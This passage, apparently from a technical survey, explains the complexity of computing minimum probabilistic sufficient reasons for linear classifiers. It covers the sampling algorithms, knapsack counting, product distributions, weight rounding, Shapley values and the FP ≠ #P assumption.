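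A randomised algorithm solves the relaxed problem for linear classifiers in polynomial time. The paper describes linear classifiers as the first class of models with such a result. The relaxation doesn't help with decision trees, because Kozachinskiy's proof that small reasons are hard to approximate also applies to the relaxed problem. In 2026, *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* still called the algorithm for linear classifiers the main positive result on small probabilistic reasons.

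### Why the highest scores are best

The algorithm depends on the lemma that, for uniformly random completions, no set of k features gives a higher probability than the k features with the highest scores.

The paper illustrates this with the weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1), the threshold 5 and the input x = (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The weighted sum is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, so the output is 1. The scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. Defining the features from the highest score to the lowest gives these probabilities:

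| Defined features | Score of the last one | Probability of output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1/4 |
| 1st | 5 | 1/2 |
| 1st and 3rd | 3 | 7/8 |
| 1st, 3rd and 4th | 2 | 1 |

For δ = 0.8, the minimum reason therefore consists of the first and third features. The best of the other nine pairs is the first and fourth features, with a probability of 5/8. The worst is the second and fifth features, which both have negative scores. Defining them lowers the probability from 1/4 to 1/8.

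Subercaseaux and colleagues prove the lemma by going through the possible values of two features in x. A shorter proof counts the points a completion loses compared with x. The completion loses a feature's score whenever it differs from x in that feature. As with Ana's loan, the output stays the same as long as the total loss is at most the margin, which is one point in this example.

Now suppose two partial instances differ only in that the first leaves feature i undefined and the second leaves feature j undefined, where i has the lower score. In a random completion, each undefined feature differs from x with probability 1/2, so we can toss one coin to decide for both i and j. If the toss makes them differ from x, the first instance loses the score of i and the second loses the score of j, which is at least as large; otherwise neither loses anything. The first therefore keeps the output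 whenever the second does. So replacing a defined feature with an undefined one that has a higher score never lowers the probability of keeping the output, and repeated swaps turn any set of k features into the top k.

The probability also never falls as k grows, because defining a feature with a positive score removes a possible loss. Once only features with negative scores are undefined, no completion can lose points, so the probability is already 1. The minimum δ-sufficient reason is therefore the top k features, for the smallest k that gives a probability of at least δ.

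### Searching with random samples

The algorithm has four steps.

1. Draw δ* uniformly at random between δ − ε and δ + ε.
2. Sort the features by score.
3. Use binary search to find the smallest k for which the top k features give a probability of at least δ*.
4. To test a size k, draw M random completions of the top k features and compare the share that gets the same output as x with δ*.

Suppose δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1 in the example above, and the algorithm draws δ* = 0.83. It starts by testing the first and third features together, whose true probability is 0.875. If the sampled share is at least 0.83, it tests one feature, whose probability is 0.5. This is too low, so it returns the pair.

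Hoeffding's inequality determines the number of samples. With M samples, the sampled share is within t of the true probability except with probability at most 2e^(−2t²M), regardless of the number of features or the size of the weights. A comparison with δ* can be wrong only if the estimate is off by more than t or the true probability is within t of δ*.

The second case includes the near-ties of the knapsack construction, which no feasible number of samples could resolve. Drawing δ* at random makes them unlikely. For any one size, the values of δ* within t of that size's probability form an interval of length 2t. The algorithm draws δ* from an interval of length 2ε, so δ* falls within the smaller interval with probability at most t/ε.

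The binary search tests about log₂ d sizes. To keep the total risk near a chosen γ, the paper sets t = εγ/log₂ d, which leads to

M = (log₂ d)² / (2ε²γ²) · ln(2 log₂ d / γ)

samples for each size. The total running time is proportional to d/(ε²γ²), apart from logarithmic factors.

Subercaseaux and colleagues acknowledge that 500 features with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01 already require heavy computation. Here t is about 0.00011, and the formula gives about 300 million samples for each size. The search tests up to nine sizes, so it may need 2.7 billion random completions, or more than a trillion random bits. Their proof adds up several failure probabilities, so it guarantees success only with probability 1 − 3γ, or 97%. Guaranteeing 99% requires replacing γ with γ/3, which raises the number of samples per size to about 3.1 billion.

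### Why near-ties are harmless

The calculation above assumes the tested sizes are fixed in advance, but the search chooses them according to δ*. It closes in on the sizes whose probabilities are nearest to δ*, which are most likely to cause a near-tie. If the range around δ contains hundreds of different probabilities, the total risk may exceed γ.

A wrong comparison at a near-tie does no harm, because the probability rises strictly with every additional feature until it reaches 1. If the top k features give a probability below 1, some completion loses more than the margin. We can start from x and change the features on which this completion loses points, one at a time, until the loss exceeds the margin. Just before the last change, the output is still the same as for x. The kth feature has a score at least as high as that of the last feature changed, so if the kth feature were also undefined,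 a completion could change it instead and get the other output. Leaving the kth feature undefined therefore lowers the probability.

So the top k features are a minimum reason for their own probability, for every k up to the first size that reaches certainty. If δ is almost equal to the probability for size k, the search can return either k or k + 1, because the top k features are a minimum reason for a value at or just below δ, and the top k + 1 features are one for a value just above it.

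The algorithm can therefore skip the random draw, compare every estimate with δ itself, and make do with an accuracy of ε. Suppose that it returns k features and that all its estimates are within ε of the truth. The probability for k features is then at least δ − ε, and the probability for k − 1 is less than δ + ε. The first probability is strictly higher than the second, so some δ* between δ − ε and δ + ε lies above the second and no higher than the first. The k features are a minimum reason for this δ*. (The search never rejects a size that guarantees the output, because every sample then agrees with x.)

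For nine tests and a total risk of γ, this takes ln(18/γ)/(2ε²) samples per size. With 500 features, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, that is 375 samples per size instead of 300 million, and the whole search needs fewer than 3,400 random completions. Subercaseaux and colleagues list a weaker dependence on ε and γ as future work, and this argument nearly eliminates the dependence on γ. The disadvantage of the simpler version is that it only guarantees that a suitable δ* exists, whereas the published algorithm returns δ* along with the reason.

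A small tolerance still requires many samples. With ε = 0.1, a customer who asks for 95% may get a reason that holds for only 85% of similar applicants. A tolerance of 0.001 takes about 3.7 million samples per size, which is still practical. The paper's example of 95% versus 94.9997% makes a good case for ignoring tiny differences, but that difference is three millionths, and a tolerance that small would take about 400 billion samples per size. Sampling is practical only with much larger tolerances.

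### Counting instead of sampling

The deterministic approximation schemes for #Knapsack are an alternative to sampling. To apply them, we drop the signs of the undefined features' scores and add the size of each negative score to the margin. If the weights are whole numbers, the completions that keep an output of 1 then correspond one-to-one to the subsets that fit in a knapsack.

In the example, the scores become 5, 1, 3, 2 and 1, and the capacity is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Eight of the 32 subsets fit, which gives the probability of 1/4 in the table.

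Combining the search with a deterministic scheme makes the whole algorithm deterministic, with no risk of failure. The scheme estimates the probability to within a factor of 1 ± ε, and since a probability is at most 1, the absolute error is at most ε. The search only has to check separately whether a reason guarantees the output, because the scheme might estimate a probability of 1 as slightly less. This requires testing only the least favourable completion.

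Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, testing one size takes about d/ε² steps by sampling and d³/ε steps with the deterministic schemes of 2011. The deterministic schemes are therefore faster only if ε is below 1/d², which is four millionths for 500 features. The more recent scheme by Jin and colleagues, which takes d²·⁴/ε¹·⁴ steps, doesn't change this threshold, because it is faster than the 2011 schemes only when ε is above 1/d¹·⁵, and sampling is faster than both in that range.

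Sampling works so well here because only reasons that hold with high probability are useful as explanations. If a candidate reason holds with a probability of one in a trillion, the search doesn't need to estimate that probability accurately, only to determine that it is far below δ.

For very small tolerances, the randomised algorithm by Chen and colleagues is the best option in theory, though it too needs exponential time to resolve differences of 2⁻ᵈ.

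### A small change in δ can change the size greatly

A reason that is minimum for a nearby δ* may be much longer or shorter than the minimum for δ. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that for some linear classifiers and inputs, raising δ to δ + ε multiplies the minimum size by nearly √d, or more precisely by at least a constant times d^(1/2−c) for any fixed c > 0. Such examples exist for every δ between 0 and 1 and every fixed increase ε with δ + ε ≤ 1.

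Their construction resembles the earlier example with one large weight and 999 small ones. For example, a classifier could have one feature with a weight of 5,000, another 10,000 features with a weight of 1 each, and a threshold of 10,000. Every feature in the input is 1.

If only the heavy feature is defined, the output is 1 when at least 5,000 of the 10,000 small features are 1, which happens with probability 50.4%. One feature is therefore enough for δ = 0.5. For δ = 0.6, the minimum reason has 26 features: the heavy one and any 25 of the others.

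Each small feature helps so little because it matters only when the others leave the sum exactly at the point where this feature decides the output, which happens with a probability of about 0.8%. Defining the feature prevents the half of these cases in which it would change the output. This raises the probability that the output stays the same by 0.4 percentage points, so a rise of ten points takes about 25 features. With a hundred times as many small features and the other numbers scaled to match, each one contributes a tenth as much, and the minimum reason for δ = 0.6 has 254 features.

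In the first of these classifiers, if a user sets δ = 0.55 and ε = 0.05, a correct answer to the relaxed problem could contain any number of features from 1 to 26. The customer's one-sided version never returns more features than the minimum for δ. The bank's version keeps the promised probability, but the reason may be nearly √d times as long as necessary. The gap can be even wider if the range extends to certainty, as in the example with 999 small weights, where it is between 1 feature and 251.

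The scores put the features in the same order for every δ, so with little extra computation the algorithm can estimate the probabilities for feature sets of several sizes and let the user decide whether an extra feature is worthwhile. In the example with 10,001 features, a user would see that the first feature achieves 50.4% and that the next 25 together add only about ten points.

### Features with different probabilities

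The lemma assumes that each undefined feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but features in real data rarely are. Most loan applicants may have a bank account, for instance, while few own a second home. A product distribution gives each feature its own probability of being 1, though the features are still independent. Under such a distribution, choosing the features with the highest scores can fail.

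Consider a classifier with weights 2 and 1 and a threshold of 3, which outputs 1 only if both features are 1. Let the first feature be 1 with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.1, and let x = (1, 1). Defining the first feature, which has the higher score, gives a probability of only 0.1, because the second is usually 0, while defining the second gives 0.99. The score measures how many points x would lose if a feature changed, but ignores how likely that change is.

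The loss can be much larger than one feature. Suppose that a bank approves a loan only if the applicant meets all of 101 conditions. Of these, 100 are routine conditions with a weight of 2 each, and an applicant meets each one with probability 0.9999. The other has a weight of 1, and only one applicant in ten meets it. An applicant who meets this rare condition is approved with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or just over 99%. The greedy method adds the 100 routine conditions first, and the probability of approval stays at or below 10% until it adds the rare one. For δ = 0.99, it returns 101 features when one is enough.

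Subercaseaux and colleagues write that their lemma also holds if all features are 1 with the same probability, but this is true only for some inputs. If the weights are 10 and −11, the threshold is 5, the input is (1, 0) and each feature is 1 with probability 0.1, then the first feature has a score of 10 and the second a score of 11. Defining only the second feature gives a probability of 0.1, because the output is then 1 only when the first feature is 1. Defining only the first gives 0.9, because the output is then 1 whenever the second feature is 0.

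The proof with the shared coin shows that the lemma requires each feature to have the same chance of differing from x. If all features are 1 with the same probability, this holds when x is all 1s or all 0s, but usually not when x contains both.

The local distributions in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* satisfy the condition for every input. Each feature independently agrees with x with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so a larger σ concentrates the distribution on inputs more similar to x. For σ = 0 the distribution is uniform, and for σ = 2 each feature agrees with x about 88% of the time. The score lemma and the sampling algorithm work unchanged. In the paper's five-feature example, before any feature is defined, the output is the same as for x with probability 71% when σ = 2, compared with 25% under the uniform distribution.

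By the same argument, choosing by score still works if the features with higher positive scores are also at least as likely to differ from x. It also works within any group of features that share the same chance of differing. If there are only a few such groups, an algorithm can try every way of dividing the k features among them and take the highest-scoring features from each. With two groups of 250 features, this leaves at most 251² = 63,001 candidates. For the bank with 101 conditions, the algorithm finds the best reason, which consists of the one rare condition and none of the routine ones.

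If every feature has its own probability, the number of combinations becomes exponential. The task is then a kind of knapsack problem with random weights: leave as many features undefined as possible while keeping the probability that their total loss exceeds the margin at or below 1 − δ. Subercaseaux and colleagues leave open whether this can be done efficiently, and expect it to need new techniques.

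### Removing features one at a time

When the probabilities are unequal, algorithms can still achieve the weaker goal of finding a locally minimal reason, from which no single feature can be removed. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) presents algorithms that remove features one by one and check each removal by sampling or approximate counting. For one type of neural network, the explanations were one-third to two-thirds shorter than reasons that hold with certainty.

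As the previous section showed, these reasons are always subset-minimal for linear classifiers, even if the features have different probabilities. In earlier experiments on decision trees, the computed reasons were provably subset-minimal in 99.8% of cases.

The simplest version of the method, which Izza and colleagues described in 2022, considers each feature only once, so the order of removal matters. In general, a feature that the algorithm has to keep at first may become removable later, because removing another feature can raise the probability. For a linear classifier, the algorithm can avoid this by removing the features with negative scores first. These removals never lower the probability. Later removals never raise it, so a feature that the algorithm then has to keep will not become removable.

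With 500 features, this takes 500 tests, while a binary search takes nine. If each estimate is within t of the true probability, the final reason holds with probability at least δ − t, and removing any of its features brings the probability below δ + t.

For the bank with 101 conditions, the method removes all 100 routine conditions and keeps the rare one, whatever order it tries them in. But it doesn't always find a shortest reason. For Marta's approval in the first section, trying to remove the income first would leave three features instead of one.

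Later research has handled unequal probabilities for a different kind of explanation. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) presents an algorithm that searches for a set of at most k features that explains a classifier's behaviour on average over all inputs. It works for any product distribution in which every value of every feature has a positive probability. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it can be applied to linear classifiers.

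With high probability, the algorithm finds a set whose average agreement is within ε of the best possible. The running time is polynomial in the number of features but contains the factor (ck/ε)ᵏ, where c is the largest number of values a feature can take. For yes/no features, k = 5 and ε = 0.1, this factor is already 10 billion.

Such a set doesn't solve the individual applicant's problem, because features that predict most decisions well may predict a particular one badly. For explanations of individual decisions, Koriche and Bounia report positive results only for relaxed versions of the problem. For linear classifiers, they cite the 2025 algorithm, which relies on equal probabilities.

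## 2021 to 2026: what the hardness means for explaining linear models in practice

The 2025 theorem rules out a fast algorithm that works for every linear classifier, every input and every δ. It does not show that the one classifier a bank uses is hard to explain. An instance can be hard only if it combines many features, weights with many digits, and a δ extremely close to the probability of some partial instance. How often these conditions occur together depends on how people train and store their models.

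### Few features or short weights

Exact counting is fast when there are few features, even if the weights have many digits. An algorithm can split the undefined features into two halves, list every sum that each half can produce, and sort both lists. It then goes up one list and down the other, counting the pairs whose total stays within the capacity. With 40 undefined features, each list has about a million entries. With 60, each has about a billion, which a large computer can still hold in memory.

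With more features, the number of bits in each weight matters. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 features with whole-number weights between −255 and 255, so the absolute value of each weight fits in 8 bits. The exact table for #Knapsack then has at most about 1,000 × 255 = 255,000 columns, and filling in its 1,000 rows takes about 2.6 × 10⁸ additions. An ordinary computer can do this in seconds, even though the counts have up to 300 digits. The bank would get the exact minimum δ-sufficient reason for any δ.

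Each extra bit in the weights doubles the work. With 16-bit weights, it takes about 6.6 × 10¹⁰ additions, which is still practical. But standard software trains linear classifiers with 64-bit floating-point numbers, which have 53 significant binary digits. Even if all 1,000 weights were of similar size, the table would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ columns, so the bank has to round its weights to use it.

### What rounding changes

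Rounding produces a slightly different classifier, and the explanations computed from the table apply to the rounded one. If the 1,000 weights are spread evenly between −255 and 255, rounding them to whole numbers typically changes the weighted sum of a random input by about 6. The sums have a standard deviation of about 2,300, so rounding changes the output for at most about one random input in a thousand.

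The change matters more for an applicant close to the threshold, because rounding might reverse the decision that the bank has to explain. The simplest remedy is to make the decisions with the rounded classifier too. Izza and colleagues tested how rounding affects the accuracy of naive Bayes classifiers, which become linear after taking logarithms. Rounding the probabilities to four decimal places lost no accuracy, and rounding to three lost a negligible amount.

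A bank that wants to keep its original weights can fill in the table twice, once with every score rounded up and once with every score rounded down. A completion keeps the output as long as the scores it loses add up to no more than the margin, so rounding up gives a lower bound on the probability and rounding down gives an upper bound. If both bounds are on the same side of δ, the comparison is correct for the original classifier. In the example with 1,000 weights, the bounds can be about nine percentage points apart with 8-bit scores, but only about 0.03 points apart with 16-bit scores.

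One reply is that some linear classifiers have no equivalent with short weights. An example is the classifier that compares two binary numbers and outputs 1 if the first is at least as large as the second. It has one feature for each digit, with weight aᵢ for digit i in the first number and −bᵢ for digit i in the second.

- If digit i is the only 1 in both numbers, they are equal, so aᵢ − bᵢ ≥ t.
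- If the first number has 1s in all the digits below i and the second has a 1 only in digit i, the first is smaller, so a₀ + … + aᵢ₋₁ − bᵢ < t.

Together these give aᵢ > a₀ + … + aᵢ₋₁, so whole-number weights must satisfy aᵢ ≥ 2ⁱ. A linear classifier that compares two 500-digit binary numbers has 1,000 features and needs a weight of at least 2⁴⁹⁹. Saburo Muroga showed that about 4,000 binary digits per weight are enough for any linear classifier with 1,000 features, and Johan Håstad proved in 1994 that some classifiers need nearly that many.

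This reply shows that rounding can't preserve every function, but it is weak evidence about trained models. Long weights alone don't make counting hard. In the comparison example, the count follows from symmetry, because the first number is larger exactly as often as the second. Also, a weight estimated from 10,000 examples typically has a statistical error of about one part in a hundred, so the data don't determine most of its 53 binary digits.

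### Tests on naive Bayes classifiers

Izza and colleagues tested exact probabilistic explanations on ten public data sets with 10 to 37 features. They trained a naive Bayes classifier on each and explained up to 200 of its decisions. For each decision, their program first found a reason that holds with certainty. If that reason had more features than a target of nine, seven or four, the program removed features, starting with the lowest-scoring, as long as the probability stayed at or above δ. It computed each probability with a version of the knapsack table, after rounding to three decimal places.

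The five data sets with the longest reasons gave these average sizes for a target of seven:

| Data set | Features | Certain | δ = 0.98 | δ = 0.90 | Seven or fewer at δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 13 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 100% |
| agaricus | 23 | 10.3 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 95% |
| mushroom | 23 | 10.7 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 96% |
| chess | 37 | 12.1 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 64% |
| kr-vs-kp | 37 | 12.2 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 64% |

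The reasons for the two mushroom data sets shrank to less than half their length, and at δ = 0.90 they still held with an average probability of over 92%. The averages for the two chess data sets don't show how much the reasons differed in length, since more than a third still had over seven features at δ = 0.90. In the other five data sets, reasons that hold with certainty had only four or five features on average, so there was little room to shorten them.

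Izza and colleagues claim only that no single feature can be removed from these reasons. For yes/no features, the lemma that Subercaseaux and colleagues proved in 2025 implies that removing the features with the lowest scores first produces a minimum δ-sufficient reason, because the features with the highest scores always remain. This does not carry over to features with more than two values, such as the colour of a mushroom's cap.

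An explanation took 0.33 seconds on average on a laptop, but higher precision took longer. For agaricus, with δ = 0.95 and a target of seven, adding a fourth decimal place raised the average time from 1.3 to 10.1 seconds, because the table became ten times as wide. At eight decimal places, one explanation would take many hours.

In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza and colleagues used sampling to explain random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, on 17 data sets with δ = 0.95. The average reason shrank from 21.5 features to 2.9 on one set of radar measurements, but only from 6.8 to 6.4 on a data set built around parity. Parity depends on whether the number of 1s is odd, so leaving a single relevant feature undefined makes both outputs equally likely.

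The same group also explained neural networks that tell two handwritten digits apart. For 0 versus 8 and δ = 0.99, approximate counting reduced the average size of a reason from 29 pixels to 10. This took nearly six minutes per image, and 11 of 100 runs hit the time limit. For decision trees, the group could also compute minimum reasons, and the reasons found by sampling were within 0.2 features of the minimum on average.

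Algorithms often perform well on problems that are hard in the worst case. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that label an input by a vote among the most similar training examples. Some of the explanation problems for these classifiers are NP-hard, but general-purpose solvers handled data sets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples in under two minutes. A solver that was fast on every benchmark may still be very slow on the next data set. For linear classifiers, sampling has a guaranteed bound on its running time, provided a tolerance is allowed.

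### Realistic inputs

In all these results, δ refers to uniformly random completions, many of which could never occur. Suppose a bank records an applicant's job type with five yes/no features, of which exactly one is 1. Only 5 of the 32 combinations are possible. With four such groups, 99.94% of all combinations describe impossible applicants, and the probability of a reason depends almost entirely on them.

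The problem is easy to fix for groups like these. The knapsack table for naive Bayes classifiers treats each group as one feature with five values, so it never counts an impossible combination. Reasons that hold with certainty also stay easy to check, because the least favourable completion takes the worst value in each group. More general rules about which inputs are possible can be as complicated as any logical formula, and then even deciding whether some possible applicant would get a different decision is as hard as satisfiability.

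Correlations are harder to handle than impossible combinations. A test of Anchor, a program that searches for short rules by sampling, shows how much the distribution matters. Izza and colleagues ran it on decision trees and asked for rules that hold with probability 0.95. When Anchor sampled from the training data of the kr-vs-kp dataset, its rules averaged 7.9 features and held for 69% of uniformly random completions. When it sampled uniformly, they averaged 3.6 features and held for 97%. Izza and colleagues count the first result against Anchor, but they used uniform completions to test rules that Anchor had built for the distribution of the training data.

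One could use the training data as the distribution. The probability of a reason is then the share of matching applicants in the data who got the same decision, which can be computed in one pass through the data. But choosing the features becomes hard, even for the simplest linear classifiers.

Suppose a bank approves only applicants who meet all of its conditions, each with a weight of 1. Every feature then has the same score for an approved applicant. If every rejected applicant in the data lacked savings, then savings alone are a reason that holds for all matching applicants in the data, but the scores don't show this. In general, finding the smallest such reason means finding the smallest set of conditions such that every rejected applicant lacks at least one of them. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. If the data contain the approved applicant once, a single rejected applicant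 who also matches the reason lowers the reason's probability to 1/2. The problem is therefore NP-hard for every δ above 1/2, even though counting the matching applicants is easy.

Another difficulty is that in a small data set, a reason may hold with probability 1 only because no other applicant matches it. There are 16,384 combinations of 14 yes/no features, so 14 features may be enough to single out one applicant in a data set of 10,000.

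*Unifying Formal Explanations* finds similar hardness for neural networks and tree ensembles, where even a subset-minimal reason for a single decision is NP-hard to find when the dataset is used as the distribution. But a polynomial-time algorithm can find a subset-minimal explanation of a model's average behaviour over the data for any model whose outputs are easy to compute, including linear classifiers.

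The data make this problem easy, since explaining average behaviour under the uniform distribution is still hard for linear classifiers. With no features defined, the average agreement is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of inputs with output 1. This number determines p when p is at least 1/2, which is always true for knapsack problems whose capacity is half the total weight. A binary search over δ would therefore reveal the count again. *Unifying Formal Explanations* lists tighter results for linear models among its open questions.

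### Shapley values

Many practitioners use Shapley values instead of sufficient reasons. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, the best-known version, in 2017. It reveals an input's features one at a time in random order and records how much each one changes the model's expected output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all orders. The Shapley–Shubik index measures voting power in the same way.

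For a weighted sum with independent features, the Shapley value is simply the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. For a decision made by comparing the sum with a threshold, there is no such formula. For Marta, whose loan the bank approved in the first example, uniformly random features give these values:

| Feature | Weight | Value for the weighted sum | Value for the decision |
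|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 6 | 3 | 0.266 |
| Owns a home | 3 | 1.5 | 0.057 |
| Has savings | 2 | 1 | 0.057 |
| Existing customer | 1 | 0.5 | 0.057 |
| Total | | 6 | 0.4375 |

Home, savings and account have equal influence on the decision, just like the three smaller shareholders in the voting example.

In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved that exact Shapley values are #P-hard to compute for logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability with the function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The proof uses the fact that the Shapley values of all features add up to the model's output for x minus its average output, so an algorithm that computes the values also yields the average.

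The model's average output is #P-hard to compute even for uniformly random inputs. Van den Broeck and colleagues show this by counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two halves with equal sums. #Knapsack is connected even more directly, because multiplying all the weights by a large number makes σ very close to a threshold. For n whole numbers and a capacity T, let the model's output be σ(2(n + 1)(s − T − 1/2)), where s is the sum of the chosen subset. The output is nearly 1 if the subset is too heavy and nearly 0 if it fits. The errors over all 2ⁿ subsets add up to less than 1/2, so rounding the sum of the outputs gives the exact number of heavy subsets.

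For the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and a capacity of 8, the factor is 8. The subset with sum 8 contributes 0.018, the one with sum 9 contributes 0.982, and those with sums 11 and 14 contribute almost exactly 1 each. The total is 3, so three of the eight subsets exceed the capacity and the other five fit.

Van den Broeck and colleagues also proved the converse for independent features. We can compute Shapley values if we know, for each k, the sum of the expected outputs over all ways to reveal k features. If we instead reveal each feature independently with probability z/(1 + z), the expected output multiplied by (1 + z)ⁿ is a polynomial in z whose coefficients are these sums. Computing the expected output for n + 1 different values of z therefore determines all the sums. So Shapley values are easy to compute whenever expected outputs are, as they are for decision trees.

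The hardness matters less for a user who is content to explain the weighted sum of a logistic regression, which is the logarithm of the predicted odds. The simple formula then applies, provided the features are independent. If they follow a naive Bayes distribution, deciding whether a Shapley value exceeds a given bound is NP-hard, even for a model that just returns the value of one feature. If the distribution is the training data, computing the Shapley values is #P-hard for the same model. Averaging the model's output takes only one pass through the data, but a Shapley value depends on exponentially many sets of revealed features.

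### Additive models

Additive models generalise linear ones by replacing each product of weight and feature with a curve or other function of that feature. People often choose them because they can look at each function separately. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) examined whether explanations for these models are also easy to compute.

If each feature has a fixed, short list of possible values, the results match those for linear classifiers. An algorithm can try every value of each feature to find the least favourable one, so it can find minimum changes and minimum sufficient reasons in polynomial time. Counting completions and computing Shapley values for a classifier are both #P-complete, but both take polynomial time when the weights are short. Shapley values for the sum itself are easy to compute. Bassan and colleagues attribute this difference to the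 threshold, which removes the additivity that makes the sum easy to analyse.

For features with continuous values, the difficulty of finding minimum sufficient reasons depends on the type of function. Finding them stays easy if the functions are smooth curves made of cubic pieces, because a formula gives each curve's lowest and highest points. If each function is a neural network or an ensemble of trees, finding those points is already hard, and finding minimum sufficient reasons becomes coNP-hard.

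Checking whether a feature ever affects the output is easier when features are continuous. Suppose the weights are 4, 4 and 1 and the threshold is 4. If all features are 0 or 1, the first two contribute 0, 4 or 8 points, so the third never matters. If features can take any value between 0 and 1, the first two can contribute 3.5 points, and the third can then decide the outcome. When continuous features contribute through smooth curves, a feature is irrelevant only if its curve is zero everywhere, which is easy to check. With 0/1 features, the question resembles asking whether a shareholder with one vote can ever change the result, and it is coNP-complete even for linear classifiers.

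Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend grouping continuous values into a few ranges before training, as many users of additive models already do, and storing the weights with fewer digits. Both change the model, so any loss of accuracy has to be measured case by case.

### Coefficients instead of feature subsets

A list of features doesn't tell an applicant how much each one mattered or in which direction. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) replace the list with a linear formula that uses at most k features and exactly reproduces the model's output for the input being explained.

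In their example, a model charges an applicant 8% interest on a loan. A two-feature formula might attribute −3 points to a low debt ratio and +11 points to a short credit history. A sufficient reason with the same two features would not show that the low debt ratio helped the applicant.

The formula should also be informative about similar applicants. Koriche and colleagues measure how much the model's outputs differ from the original output across the applicants to whom the formula assigns the same value. This "relevance error" generalises the failure probability of a δ-sufficient reason. Minimising it is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, so they instead minimise the "fidelity error", the average squared difference between the formula and the model on random inputs.

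For the local distributions described earlier, the relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ times the fidelity error. With five features, this factor is 1.9 when σ = 2 and 32 when the inputs are uniformly random, so the bound is useful mainly for local explanations.

The group gives two algorithms. One uses integer programming to find the best formula for a given sample of inputs, which takes seconds on small and medium data sets. The other is faster and runs in polynomial time, but its formula may be somewhat worse. In tests, both had lower relevance error than LIME, a popular tool that also fits small linear formulas. LIME's formulas often fail to reproduce the model's output for the input they are meant to explain.

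For linear classifiers, this approach avoids exact counting, since it only needs the outputs on a sample. But it doesn't provide the simple statement that a δ-sufficient reason does. An applicant can understand "95% of people who share these two features get the same decision" without knowing what a coefficient is.

### Whether complexity measures interpretability

Barceló and colleagues noted several limits of their 2020 ranking of models by the computational complexity of answering queries about them. The ranking depends on which queries are chosen, and they suggest that a more robust definition would have to avoid relying on specific queries. The ranking also covers only explanations of single decisions, although people may want to understand a model as a whole.

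The ranking also doesn't account for an explanation's length. An algorithm instantly finds the 251-feature reason from the earlier example, but it is too long for anyone to use. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people could handle only four or five interacting variables at once.

The best defence of the measure is that people can only read an explanation if someone can compute it. If a bank must guarantee that the reason it gives an applicant is as short as possible, computational hardness limits what it can promise, whatever the applicant's abilities. Bassan and colleagues use the 2020 definition in this spirit, to challenge the assumption that a model with a readable formula must be easy to explain.

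Their results also show a weakness in the definition, because a model's ranking changes with the range of values its features can take. A linear classifier's ranking also depends on whether its weights are written in binary or unary, although a person reading a weight of 200 has the same task either way.

Evidence about how well people understand explanations does not clearly favour one form. *Unifying Formal Explanations* cites studies in which short lists of decisive features helped people predict a model's outputs better than additive scores did. Koriche and colleagues argue that coefficients are easier to interpret because they show direction and size, but their experiments measure error and running time and involve no human readers.

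Barceló and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case analysis with parameters that describe more precisely how hard a model is to explain in practice. For linear classifiers, two natural choices are the number of digits in the weights and the distance between δ and the nearest probability of a candidate reason.

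## 1979 to 2026: the assumption that counting is not polynomial

The 2025 theorem assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every counting problem in #P. Valiant defined this class in 1979, and nobody has proved the assumption since. In autumn 2026, AI models refuted a stronger assumption about satisfiability, sped up the search for subset sums and proved an algebraic version of the conjecture that counting is hard.

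### What FP ≠ #P means

If FP ≠ #P, every polynomial-time algorithm gets the size of the smallest δ-sufficient reason wrong for infinitely many inputs, because an algorithm that failed on only finitely many could be corrected with a table of the right answers. The assumption does not determine how common the failures are or how long a correct algorithm would take. A correct algorithm might take n^(log n) steps, for example, which is slower than any polynomial but much faster than 2ⁿ.

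Authors often write the assumption as "P ≠ #P". As written, this is trivially true, because P contains yes/no problems and #P contains functions. The binary search in the first section showed that the exact yes/no counterpart of FP = #P is P = PP. *Additional properties of parity based bit-counting complexity classes and hierarchies* (2026) gives the general form, P^PP = P^#P, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve the same yes/no problems with a solver for either class.

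P ≠ NP implies FP ≠ #P, but nobody knows whether the converse holds. The theorem therefore assumes only the weaker statement, FP ≠ #P, and its conclusion could still hold if P = NP.

If P = NP but FP ≠ #P, minimum δ-sufficient reasons would be easy to find for decision trees but still hard to find for linear classifiers. Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1983 that approximate counting would then be easy for every problem in #P, so only exact counting would remain hard. The hardness result for δ = 1/2 would not hold, because it assumes P ≠ NP.

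If counts could be checked in polynomial time, they could also be found in polynomial time. Suppose that a polynomial-time algorithm could check any claim of the form "exactly m assignments satisfy this formula". Checking the claim for m = 0 would decide satisfiability, so P would equal NP. The question "are there at least m solutions?" would then be in NP, with the true count as its witness, so it could also be answered in polynomial time. *Nonstabilizerness of quantum tensor network states is intractable in two dimensions* (2026), a physics paper, includes a proof of this result. If a bank states the exact probability of a reason, an applicant therefore has no general way to check the figure in polynomial time unless FP = #P.

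### Toda's theorem

Toda's theorem reduces the whole polynomial hierarchy to counting. Seinosuke Toda's 1989 proof has two steps, and satisfiability is enough to illustrate both.

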